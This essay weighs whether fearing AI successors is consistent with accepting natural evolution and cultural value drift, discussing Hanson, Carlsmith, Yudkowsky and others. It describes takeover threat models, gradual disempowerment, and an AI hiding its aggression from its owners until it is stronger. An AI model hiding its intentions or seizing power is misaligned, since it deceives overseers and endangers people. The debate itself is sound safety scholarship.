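Powell and Buchanan conclude that intentional modification could do more for human well-being than natural evolution, because it can overcome constraints that limit evolution. They also think it could be morally preferable, since evolution wastes life and often involves suffering on a massive scale. Their argument doesn't justify every edit, but it does mean that a fair comparison has to include the harm from doing nothing.

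In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan attacks the idea that the natural is always good. He regards human enhancement as more or less bound to happen and asks how a liberal democracy should manage it. In a review of the book, also titled *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Jotterand objects that people should keep asking whether to pursue enhancement at all, because one society's choices could affect the whole species. This is a good reason to keep debating the choice publicly, but it doesn't show that undirected change would be safer.

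### Is human nature too finely balanced to alter?

Critics of enhancement argue that evolution has had a very long time to fit human traits together, so altering one will probably damage others. Powell and Buchanan call a strong version of this argument the master engineer analogy. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* describes it as the claim that evolution has made humans the dominant species by a process beyond our understanding, so interference is likely to make things worse.

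The New Atlantis defends the idea of a balanced whole without comparing evolution to an engineer. It notes that many genes have stayed much the same for very long periods, and that new traits tend to arise from small mutations that change how those genes interact. It compares the body to society as conservatives see it, a store of slowly accumulated wisdom that is dangerous for planners to disturb. The New Atlantis' *Human Nature is Here to Stay* adds that enhancing desirable traits precisely and without side effects will be very difficult, if not impossible.

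Even an enhancement that works may do harm as well as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot to make more errors.

Buchanan replies, in an interview that The New Atlantis quotes, that we are "cobbled together beings" with crude solutions to short-term problems. He and Powell list a dozen deficiencies of evolution, including that it produces many poor designs and that selection favours survival over what would be best.

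The sickle-cell allele shows that an evolved balance can be a cruel one. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a blood disease that can be fatal. Suppose that people with no copy leave 10% fewer descendants than people with one, and people with two leave none. Selection then keeps the allele at a frequency of

*q* = *s* / (*s* + *t*) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

where *s* is the reproductive cost of having no copy and *t* is the cost of having two. About one child in 120 would be born with the disease in every generation. The balance is stable, but only because the deaths from anaemia offset the protection against malaria.

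Powell and Buchanan accept that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain some truth, and they want rules for deciding when to be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues offer one such rule. Before trying to improve a trait, they would ask why humans haven't already evolved the improvement.

Sometimes there is a good answer. Food used to be scarce, so a brain that used more energy would have been a handicap, but many people can now afford the extra calories. No natural process could give every child exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, but doctors could do so by choosing embryos. An easy way to switch off fertility would suit many people, but it would not have helped their ancestors to reproduce. Under the rule, people should be cautious when there is no good answer. This applies to drugs that let people sleep less, because sleep has important functions that scientists don't fully understand.

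In the journal version of *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), Powell and Buchanan object to rules based on a trait's evolutionary history, because what a trait did for our ancestors can mislead us about what would happen if we changed it now. They would look instead at how causes interact as a body develops.

The critics are right to be wary of changing complex traits in the next few decades, because a single gene can affect many traits. But their caution doesn't support the second premise. If human nature is a precious balance, evolution won't reliably preserve it for a million years either. Selection may keep useful traits much the same while conditions are stable, but may change them once different traits lead to more offspring. People who value the present balance therefore have a reason to protect it from natural selection as well as from genetic engineering.

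### Fitness and worth

Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than their victims, but nobody would think this outcome was good. Desmond similarly argues that population size and ecological dominance are unsatisfactory measures of human success, even though biologists call ants one of evolution's great success stories on that basis. A trillion miserable people who dominated the planet would score very well on both measures.

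Bostrom and colleagues note that some traits people value, such as health, good eyesight and musical talent, probably helped our ancestors survive or attract mates. This helps explain how evolution could produce so much that people love. But natural selection doesn't aim at human well-being or the collective good, as *Great minds think different* points out. When conditions change, it can stop favoring traits that people value. Many people now live better lives because they have fewer children than they could, yet selection works against any inherited traits that lead them to make that choice.

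So we have to judge a natural future by what life in it would be like, rather than treat the natural baseline as a standard of goodness. If our evolved descendants would be loving, curious and happy, that is a reason to welcome them, and we would have to judge an AI future by whether it offered lives as good.

The baseline also doesn't justify causing the same harm by other means. If evolution would eventually make our descendants miserable, we would have a reason to try to change its course, but no excuse for building machines that would make people miserable sooner.

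## If human values will change anyway, is it inconsistent to fear AI?

Human values can change much faster than human genes. A typical gene variant favoured by natural selection takes tens of thousands of years to spread, but a society can change its views on slavery, marriage or religion in a few generations. The debate about AI has therefore moved from genes to values. If our great-grandchildren will have different values from ours whatever we do, it may seem inconsistent to fear AIs because their values would differ too.

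Robin Hanson has argued this point forcefully. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told the podcaster Ivan that culture is a kind of natural selection, only faster. People get their genes once, from two parents, but they pick up habits and values from many others throughout their lives, including people their own age, and can pass them on straight away. The conditions that culture has to adapt to are also changing faster. By Hanson's estimate, the world economy used to double about every thousand years and now doubles in under twenty. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he says that people who live to be old see the world change, apparently even in its deepest values.

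### Hanson's consistency argument

In May 2023, Hanson, in *Overcoming Bias*, gave readers a piece of advice: "To appreciate an AI future, consider a future without AI." He had already described such a future in Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post from that spring, using three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, meaning that people with much the same genes can live by very different values.
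2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at about the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If these predictions are right, our descendants will soon have very different values. Researchers call an AI "unaligned" when it doesn't share or serve the goals people want it to have, and Hanson points out that our descendants would be unaligned too. If the change came soon enough, we would still be alive, and they would be more powerful than us and in conflict with us.

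The argument depends most on the third assumption. At today's pace, values might take centuries to become that alien, and nobody alive today would see the result. It is also hard to see what besides AI or emulated minds would speed up the economy fiftyfold in a century. So this "default" future may itself include AI.

Hanson restated the argument in September 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work on AI safety, expect any superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their reasoning roughly as follows:

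1. Knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances.
2. So we can't predict what the AIs we start today will want once they are powerful enough to kill us.
3. Killing us would help them get most of the things they could want.
4. Minds that feel joy or embody anything of value are rare, so these AIs probably won't be among them.

Hanson objects that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. If we divide all future creatures changed by selection or training into a small "us" and a big "them", however we do it, we can't predict what the big group will want, and it will be far stronger. By the same reasoning, it will kill us, so we would have to stop any changed descendants from existing. And since neither group would be happy, it's not clear why anyone should care which one won. Hanson thinks this is absurd and concludes that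 something in the reasoning must be wrong.

He doubts three of the claims behind it. He thinks joy is likely to be common. He also thinks we can probably infer something, even if not everything, about what AIs will want later from their past training. And he thinks people may not lose all influence at an early stage, because there could be a long period in which they watch how AIs behave and reward what they like.

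The objection works against the argument as Hanson paraphrases it, but it leaves out most of what we know about our descendants. We expect our great-grandchildren to love their children because billions of people have grown up in thousands of cultures and most of them loved theirs, not because we have worked out from first principles what natural selection produces. We have no such record for a new kind of mind. So someone can agree that selection is a poor guide to what a mind will want and still be much more confident about humans than about AIs.

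### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite examples are human ones. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness, which once led them to energy-rich food, but people later invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Sex with contraception is another example. In a passage Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI would likewise invent "its own sucralose version of subservience" if it gained the power.

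When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay in January 2026, Falk Lieder replied there that these tastes were predictable. A mind with limited resources needs quick ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. Each detector checks only a few features, and imprecisely, so something new that has those features will set it off whether or not it is useful. If so, engineers could work out where an AI's training is likely to misfire, then fix the problem or keep the AI out of those situations.

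Erich Grunewald answered that Lieder's theory explains ice cream but not a peacock's tail. No one could have predicted poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism from natural selection either. With the theory, we might be able to predict that something will go wrong with an AI, but often not what will go wrong.

Grunewald seems right about prediction. His list could also comfort an optimist, because the unpredictable wants on it are some of the best things in human life. But that is a human judgment, and humans naturally approve of what they happen to enjoy. An AI that loved something pointless would presumably approve of its own tastes too.

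Another reader in the same discussion quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders select strongly against aggression. Companies similarly drop or retrain chatbots that offend or endanger people. This supports Hanson's view that we can shape AIs as we go along. However, breeders select only on behaviour they can see, and an AI, unlike a dog, might have a reason to hide its aggression until it was stronger than its owner. The comparison also weakens as AIs do more of the work of building their successors.

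### Have values changed that much since antiquity?

If people in every age have wanted the same basic things, Hanson is wrong about how far the values of human descendants would drift. He argued about this in 2023 in recorded conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, among others. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases each of them.

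Grace suspected that the changes were mostly in instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else. More basic values, such as wanting to experience happiness, might form a stable core. Hanson answered that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us. He also thought that people rarely know which of their goals are fundamental. For example, they can't say whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money.

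Mowshowitz thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, brought to the present, would be shocked for a while and then see a great deal of good in it. Longer lives and better houses would help, but such a visitor would also come to accept most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson listed things that might go on bothering them:

- People no longer worship the old gods or honour their family lines.
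- They talk back to elders and authorities.
- They are more self-indulgent and promiscuous, and put romance above duty to family.
- They command and destroy nature on a vast scale.

Mowshowitz replied that many of the old rules had kept order and prosperity in a poorer world, and that much ancient worship was a practical bargain, so someone who sacrificed to Apollo for results might stop if they learned it made no difference. Hanson doubted this, because most people don't experience their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to an end.

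In a third conversation, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that people still read the Socratic dialogues after almost 2,500 years because the questions in them remain relevant. This is weaker evidence of lasting human concerns than it seems. Ancient books mostly survive because later generations thought they were worth copying, so we hear far more from the ancients who resemble us.

None of the speakers could test what a Greek would think after years of reflection, but much of the disagreement is about how to describe a value, as Hanson himself noticed. Someone may accept losing a favourite song as long as people still like hip hop, losing hip hop as long as people still like music, or even losing music as long as people still enjoy something complex and difficult that takes skill. Hanson could find no principle for where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve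 whatever they do value.

If the common core is described too abstractly, it offers no reassurance. If all that humans share across the ages is that they "pursue goals", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips shares it too. The core has to be general enough to include ancient Greeks and specific enough that an AI could lack it. Love of one's children, grief, friendship, jokes and music all seem to qualify. Hanson's examples are mostly about who deserves obedience and how people should behave. He is probably right that people have changed enormously in those respects, but what makes them laugh or cry has changed much less.

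### What Hanson himself wants

Hanson also prefers some futures to others, and his preferences explain why human drift worries him less than most people. In 2016 Econlib (2016) published his answers to questions from the economist Bryan Caplan about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on a society of "ems", or emulated human brains. He scored futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best:

| Future | Score |
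|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally die out | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the stage of emulated minds, with a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Reaching emulated minds is worth three points on this scale, thirty times as much as the survival of biological humans. Caplan called human extinction the worst thing that could happen, and said that even an infinite number of emulated minds wouldn't make up for it. He also suspected that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knows, and couldn't see how Hanson reconciled that with his optimism about the distant future. Hanson replied that a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge.

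These scores are about ems, which would begin with human memories and feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about minds that come out of training with wants of their own. Someone could accept every score in the table and still rate a future run by such minds near zero.

In Info-Tech's 2026 interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson says it matters little to him whether the future shares his cultural values. He wants civilisation to grow, as long as it consists of beings who find their lives about as meaningful as most humans ever have. He most fears a world government competent enough to enforce rules that permanently stop growth.

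Yet he now spends much of his time warning about changes in human values, which he calls cultural drift. He told Ivan that there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures in 1700, most of them close to starvation, so a village that adopted harmful customs soon disappeared. Nations then absorbed the villages, and today's elites share something close to a single world culture. That culture is rich and peaceful enough to survive its mistakes for a long time. Meanwhile, its surroundings change about fifty times faster than they used to, and activists keep changing its values for reasons unrelated to its survival.

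Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects a decline like that of the Roman Empire, after which fast-growing religious groups would take over. The Amish now number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. Hanson thinks they could dominate in another couple of centuries, but at that rate they would number only about 410 million after 200 years. They would need nearly 290 years to reach today's world population, assuming their way of life and birth rate survived the growth.

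Ivan asked why someone who welcomes AI descendants should mind any of this. Hanson answered that he would put up with a great deal to keep civilisation going. Beyond that, he thinks people should pick the few things they care about most and attach them to something that can survive competition. For him these include open inquiry, which the Amish don't value. He would treat AI the same way, asking which AI future he likes best and pushing towards it. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he again warns that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present order.

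His position is consistent, but he still cares what our successors value. He too wants to influence those values, though only a little, and he doubts that people can save more than a few of the things they love.

### Why drift may call for more steering

Hanson thinks people fear AIs more than future humans because they "other" AIs, treating them as an alien group and assuming the worst. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he blames this partly on prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly on fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

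Joe Carlsmith replied in 2024 that some differences do deserve fear. In his example, if Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you aren't a bigot for worrying when Bob gains power. He adds that people like Yudkowsky are willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't object to silicon. So the accusation depends on whether AIs would be no worse than future humans.

Suppose Hanson is right that human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants' world was worthless by our standards, and that we would still think so after full reflection. Carlsmith, unlike Hanson, argues that if we care about the future being good, this drift is a second danger rather than a reason to relax about AI, and we should try harder to influence what future people value.

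We can't choose between the two lessons on consistency alone, and the same was true of the argument from evolution. But Carlsmith's lesson is more natural for anyone who already cared what the future contains, because learning of a second threat to it is a strange reason to stop caring.

Hanson's best reply, which Lantz reports he made to Mowshowitz, is that controlling long-run change would take some form of global government, which people have little experience with and which carries enormous dangers. He also told Grace that such control would be neither feasible nor fair. Parents raise children to be like them but also let them choose, and if people in 1960 had fixed what all future computers could be like, the result would probably have been bad. Grace suggested delaying change to gain more control, but Hanson doubted that a delay would make much difference in the long run. Mowshowitz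 accepted global control as necessary to avoid an AI that destroys everything good. He and Hanson largely agree about how strange the future could get, but they disagree about whether that strangeness or a world government is the greater risk.

Steering could also be much gentler than Hanson suggests. Carlsmith says it needn't fix today's opinions for ever, because people can leave room for changes they would approve of on reflection. He also argues that influencing who comes to exist isn't brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that training today's AIs is less innocent, because it doesn't create a mind from scratch. He is also still somewhat uneasy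 about controlling the values of future people, and thinks AI researchers should be too.

### Our descendants' gladness and Aristotle's

A common argument for letting values drift is that we are glad our ancestors didn't prevent it. If the Greeks had managed to freeze human values, we wouldn't exist as we are. Our descendants will presumably be just as grateful if we let their values change.

Carlsmith accepts that they will be grateful but thinks their gratitude can't help us choose between possible futures, because almost anyone who comes into existence with certain values is glad that the process didn't produce someone with different ones. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't interfered, because interference would have meant less suffering.

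He suggests asking the Greeks instead whether, on reflection, they would be glad that they hadn't made our values more Greek. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. On a traditional view of moral progress, we could explain to him why no one is by nature another person's property and bring him to agree. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. In this sense, a change in values is progress if earlier people would endorse it once they fully understood it, and value drift if they wouldn't.

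This creates a problem for Hanson, who thinks reasoned argument has had little to do with how values changed. Suppose the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection. If our descendants differ from us as we differ from the Greeks, we should expect to be horrified by them after full reflection too, which is hardly a reason to let values change that way. But if the Greeks would come to accept our values on reflection, much of the change since then was progress rather than drift, and human descendants look less alarming than Hanson's comparison with AI requires.

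A position between these options may be possible. People could endorse a change even if reasons played no part in causing it. Suppose a country freed its slaves only because wage labour had become cheaper. Aristotle might still come to agree that it did the right thing. So even if Hanson is right about what drives history, the results need not be horrifying. But if reasons play no part in the process, good results are a matter of luck, whether our descendants are human or AI.

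Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. Nobody can ask Aristotle whether he would come to approve of the modern world, so the test doesn't measure how much of history was progress. But it does imply that people should want future change they could come to approve of, and they can want that from both AIs and great-grandchildren.

### Shared biology

People may have good reasons to worry more about AI descendants than human ones, even if they should worry about both. The most common reason is that future humans will have human bodies and brains. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Grace suggested that AIs could have any values at all while humans couldn't, perhaps because humans are a particular kind of biological creature. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC,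 and he attributed this to how biological humans work.

Hanson answers that anthropology shows how malleable humans are. When he asked people about this in 2023, most presumed that even unaligned humans would share far more of their values than unaligned AIs would, but he complains in Overcoming Bias that they could say little about why. He also thinks AIs will begin with much of our inheritance. We make children act as if they share our values until they really do, and companies have similar reasons to make AIs act that way, because such AIs sell. Carlsmith objects that an AI trained to fit into the human economy may still not have values much like ours.

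The evidence on human evolution supplies part of the missing explanation. Genes for complex traits change slowly, so people a thousand years from now will almost certainly have much the same capacity for love, grief and boredom, unless someone edits it out. Culture determines what they grieve over, but it works on the same emotions. Nothing comparable ties an AI's goals to ours. This is a reason to favour humans over AI for at least the next few thousand years, but a weaker one over a million years, or if people begin to rewrite their own brains.

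But shared emotions don't guarantee decent behaviour. People with genes almost identical to ours have kept slaves and massacred their neighbours. Biology makes it likely that our descendants will share some of our concerns, but it doesn't ensure that they will care about us.

Mowshowitz also said that he was partial to humans and thought this was good. Hanson replied with a theory of which loyalties make evolutionary sense. He calls groups such as your family or region "fertile factions", because favouring them helps to spread your genes or your ideas. Favouring your own generation over later ones doesn't help, and neither does keeping everyone on Earth so that Earth people never become a minority. He thinks the same is true of favouring biological minds over artificial ones, provided that AIs carry on our ideas. However, a loyalty isn't right just because it is likely to spread, or wrong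 because it isn't. And if AIs carried on none of what we care about, the theory wouldn't even give us a reason to think that favouring biological minds was a mistake.

### The range of possible minds

Human values vary in many ways, but they all come from one kind of brain. Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson treats AI as one more "us against them" division, even though possible AI minds differ from one another in vastly more ways than people do. One reader would be sad if the future shared all of today's values, because that would mean we had failed to learn, but still thinks a world run by most theoretically possible minds would be a disaster.

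Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" (2009) makes the classic argument for this fear, which is that human values have many parts and leaving out just one could ruin the future. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If that is right, an AI with nearly all of our values isn't good enough.

Hanson replies that the range of possible minds matters less than which ones people will build. According to Lantz, he told Aaronson that critics unfairly compare AIs of the very far future with humans of today. Hanson thinks the first AIs will be a lot like us because they will have learned from our culture, and that by the time AIs have become very strange, humans might be strange too. Aaronson agreed with focusing on the likely AIs, since nobody knows how to pick a "random" point among all possible values. He also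 found it hard to imagine something clever enough to take over the world but completely uninteresting.

"An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), Carlsmith's next essay, unexpectedly gives Hanson's side some support. If tiny differences in values lead to worthless futures when a powerful mind pursues its values to the limit, the same should be true of differences between humans. Your neighbour's values, after long reflection, might differ from yours enough to make their ideal universe worthless to you. So anyone who fears AI purely because value is fragile also has reason to fear a human with the same power.

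That is an uncomfortable result, but few people need to rely on the argument in such a pure form. No human has ever been able to rearrange the whole world to suit one set of values, and most people's ideal worlds would at least include other people. Y and Z disagree about music, for example, but each would let the other live. Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives people little control over which of the many possible AIs they get, and if that is right, the wide range is a good reason for greater fear. In Lantz's account, Hanson thinks it will be easy to get good enough behaviour from the first AIs but impossible to guarantee what later ones will become. The two sides therefore disagree about engineering when it comes to the first AIs, and the fact that human values drift can't settle that. Their disagreement about later AIs is over values, since Hanson doesn't much mind losing control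 of minds he counts as his descendants.

### Consciousness

Future humans will almost certainly have feelings, because their brains will work like ours, but AIs might not. According to Lantz, Grace told Hanson that a world in which a process with no experience made a number go up would lack whatever she cares about. A reader of Overcoming Bias went further, saying they would welcome the end of humanity if assured that its successors would be conscious.

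Hanson first answered that if customers care whether their AIs have experiences, they will pay more for AIs that seem to have them, perhaps 5% more for a cook or a chauffeur. He added that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. Grace thought people might prefer servants without feelings. She also doubted that engineers could simply add joy as a module, or that buyers would think much about the long-term ethics.

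The weak step is inferring that an AI has feelings because it seems to. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about feelings, so they can describe joy convincingly whether or not they feel any. A customer who pays extra for an AI that seems joyful can't check whether it is.

Hanson also replies that nobody will ever find physical proof of consciousness, so either everything that behaves in complex ways has it or nothing does. He thinks joy is probably common among minds. In a passage Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a machine could feel joy, but only "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability."

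If we can't prove that anyone else is conscious, we have to judge by analogy with ourselves, and the analogy is far stronger for a human brain than for a computer program. So we can consistently worry more that AIs lack consciousness than that future humans will, without being sure that AIs lack it. The worry also applies to Bostrom's uploads, who could end up with an unconscious economy through outsourcing, but not to ordinary human descendants. For people who think value depends on experience, this difference matters more than any change in customs since ancient Greece.

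### Violence in the near term

The plainest reason to fear AI more than human descendants is that it might kill people alive today. Human values have changed many times without descendants killing off older generations. Hanson responds in Overcoming Bias that this may not last if values start to change much faster, and asks readers how sure they are that human descendants would be less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. He hopes older minds could retire and live off their investments, but admits that this is far from assured if culture changes as much in a decade as it would in a thousand years at current rates. He also admits that a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely to respect property than a world of competing AIs.

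In Info-Tech, Hanson points out that workers could kill all the retirees and take their savings but don't, even though most workers don't care about most retirees. He would like the transition to AI to preserve property rights in the same way.

However, retirees have an advantage that humans might lack. Young workers expect to be old one day and want the rules to protect them then, but AIs won't grow up to be human. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that laws will still bind AIs once they hold most of the hard power.

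Hanson's history of earlier transitions is mixed evidence too. He estimates that when farming reached a new area, about half of the resulting farmers were newcomers and half were local foragers who had joined them. When modern humans took off, perhaps 10% of the earlier human population took part and the rest got "set aside". He offers these figures to show that more than a handful of people usually benefit, but they are less encouraging for anyone who thinks biological humans may be among those set aside.

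A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay gives a better reason for optimism. AIs may not see themselves as one side in a conflict with humans, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. Any AI planning a takeover would have to tell others, and each of them might expose the plan. Another reader replied that this protects humans only if many of the AIs are reliably on our side. Otherwise, the result for humans could be much the same even if the AIs don't unite.

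In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson concedes that it would be pretty bad if AIs killed off humans. His argument about drifting values gives no reason to think such killing is less likely. Someone could accept that our descendants' values will be as foreign to us as ours would be to an ancient Egyptian, and still fear AI much more than that change because they think AI has a real chance of killing their children.

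## Do gradual change and descent make a moral difference?

Natural evolution would change humans over thousands of generations, each the children of the one before. AI could replace humans within decades, and no AI has human parents in the ordinary sense. People who are calm about evolution but fear AI often point to the difference in speed or descent. If neither difference matters morally, it is much easier to argue that the two futures are alike.

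### How small steps add up

Scott Aaronson thinks the rate of change matters most. In his conversation with Hanson, as Lantz paraphrases it, he suggests that people are fine with each generation changing by 1%, even if this eventually leads to a very different future. An abrupt takeover worries him much more, partly because people would have much less chance to influence whatever was replacing them. He compares it to an alien invasion, or to our ancestors' contact with earlier human species, which they interbred with a little but mostly wiped out.

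Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each generation keeps 99% of what the last one valued, and that nothing lost ever comes back. After *n* generations, the share left is 0.99ⁿ:

| Generations | Years, at 29 per generation | Share of the original values left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 99% |
| 69 | about 2,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 37% |
| 460 | about 13,000 | 1% |

At this rate, people would lose nearly everything their ancestors valued long before natural selection could make their bodies unrecognisable.

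Real values don't disappear in equal units, and some may hardly change at all. If 30% of what people value were as stable as love for their children, about 31% would still be left after 460 generations. But the example still shows that someone can accept every small change and hate the result. Each generation judges only its own 1% change, using values that have already shifted. People in the 460th generation may be content with values that would have horrified the first.

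### Whose time counts?

Hanson told Aaronson that AI change will be continuous too, because each new version won't be very different from the old one. But small steps can still produce fast change if they come often enough. If each version of an AI kept 99% of the previous version's values and a new version came out every month, only about 1% of the original values would be left after 38 years.

Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it might change faster than other descendants would. He replied that he wasn't sure why he should care about clock time, rather than how many events the key creatures live through. If digital minds thought a thousand times as fast as humans, they would live through 13,000 years of experience in 13 calendar years. If they lost 1% of their values every 29 years of experience, the change would feel as gradual to them as it does in the human example,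 but a human born at the start would see all of it by age 13.

So it matters whose experience we count. Hanson told Zvi Mowshowitz that he didn't expect change to happen faster than we can adapt. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said he meant whoever dominates the economy. He thought they would keep up even if the economy doubled every year. If they were AIs, they might keep up while humans fell far behind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this kind of problem asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thinking and institutions don't.

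A reader of Aaronson's blog post *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* pointed out that a new human needs about 20 years to learn how the world works. If the world changed completely every five years, much of what children learned would be out of date before they were adults.

Hanson had explained in 2012 why faster change causes trouble. The post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints his reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that human power has grown faster and faster, and that values change faster when power does. Because lifespans haven't shortened, people see more change in one lifetime and spend more of their lives alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. To make the point, Hanson rewrote one of Muehlhauser and Salamon's warnings about machines, replacing the machines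 with "descendants".

In the 1% example, grandparents would share 98% of their values with their grandchildren. If change were fifty times as fast, two generations would see as much change as 100 do in the example, and grandparents would share only 37% of their values with their grandchildren.

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson adds that descendants have always become powerful enough to win most conflicts with ancestors who are still alive. He expects AIs to do the same, and thinks preventing this would require ancestors to gain unprecedented powers over their descendants.

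Hanson aims to show that AI isn't special, and he may be right that very rapid change in human culture would cause similar conflicts. But this doesn't make AI similar to natural evolution. Evolution is so slow that nobody would have to live under successors as different from them as we are from *Homo erectus*. AI could put people now alive in that position, and they would have good reason to object.

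### Slow disasters and fast improvements

Gradual change usually protects things people care about. Nobody has to be killed to make room for the next generation, although natural selection works partly through early deaths. Parents and children live together for decades and normally love each other, so the people with the new values have a reason to look after those with the old ones.

Gradual change also leaves time to object and to correct mistakes. Aaronson thinks a world in which humans and AIs change together could be good if they stay in "tight feedback loops", with each constantly responding to the other. He notes that even a huge corporation contains people whom others can hold responsible. Hanson agrees that the near future looks reasonable if AIs stay in such a loop with their customers and builders. Slowness also helps people find out whether they dislike something or are just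 not used to it. Aaronson imagines that Plato would be completely disoriented by the modern world at first but might find it ordinary after a decade.

None of this protects people if a slow change takes away their power to respond. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, described such a future in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that liberal democracy spread because of competition between states, not moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. Once AIs can do all the work and fighting, governments will no longer need their citizens and will lose this reason to treat them well.

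Duvenaud and his co-authors call this process gradual disempowerment. It could happen without any dramatic event. A government might first use AI to collect taxes, then to police protests, and eventually to run the army. Each change might look like a sensible way to save money. A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* points out that some versions of gradual disempowerment wouldn't violate anyone's property rights.

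The essay *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a similar argument about competition between digital minds. It argues that people who expect business to continue more or less as usual, just faster, picture only the early part of the transition, which humans can still understand. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least some lines of them will probably try to spread as fast as they can. Even if the first ten years went well, humans could later lose out to those lines.

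Lantz suggests that people who fear AI are worried about catastrophes rather than drift. He compares these catastrophes, states in which a civilisation could get stuck for good, to rocks in front of a canoe, as opposed to distant shores. Gradual change can also lead to such states, but it gives people more time to see them coming, and people can avoid them only if they still control the direction of change.

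A fast change can also be much better than a slow one. In 1780 Pennsylvania passed a law to abolish slavery gradually. People who were already enslaved could remain so for life, and children born to enslaved mothers after the law took effect had to serve until they were 28. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States in 1865. Gradual abolition had no moral advantage for someone enslaved in Pennsylvania in 1780. If AI research produced a safe cure for dementia next year, it would likewise be better to introduce it immediately than over 13,000 years.

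So gradualness is valuable as a means, not in itself, and it is most useful when people don't know whether a change will be good and couldn't undo a bad one. Both are true of handing the world over to AI. Even someone who hopes for that outcome therefore has a reason to want it to happen slowly, though they would have to weigh this against the benefits people would miss in the meantime.

### Are AIs our descendants?

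In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that it is a mistake to see future human-level AIs as rival aliens, because they are "literally our descendants".

Hanson argues that AIs will carry our "genes", a word he uses in an unusual sense to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. On this definition, most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. AI companies are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on. Hanson concludes that an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

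An obvious objection to calling AIs descendants is that they have no DNA. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers that he uses "descendants" as a technical term from the general theory of selection, in which inheritance through DNA is just one special case. A thing's descendants in this sense are the similar things it causes to exist later, if they share its tendency to produce more of the same.

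*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memes, objects that Hanson's definition confuses different kinds of inheritance. The post describes a human being as a collection of separate lineages, each with its own generations. AIs would probably inherit many of our memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, but none of our DNA. The post therefore argues that people who protest aren't making an evolutionary mistake, because they are objecting to competition between one lineage and another. It also points out that Hanson's definition would count even the gut bacteria a person excretes as descendants.

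Hanson can define "descendants" to include AIs, but he can't then assume that they deserve what people normally feel they owe their children. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment points out that we could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon our child, but we wouldn't treat it like one. Anyone who claims that AIs deserve a parent's trust would have to show that they resemble children in the ways that matter.

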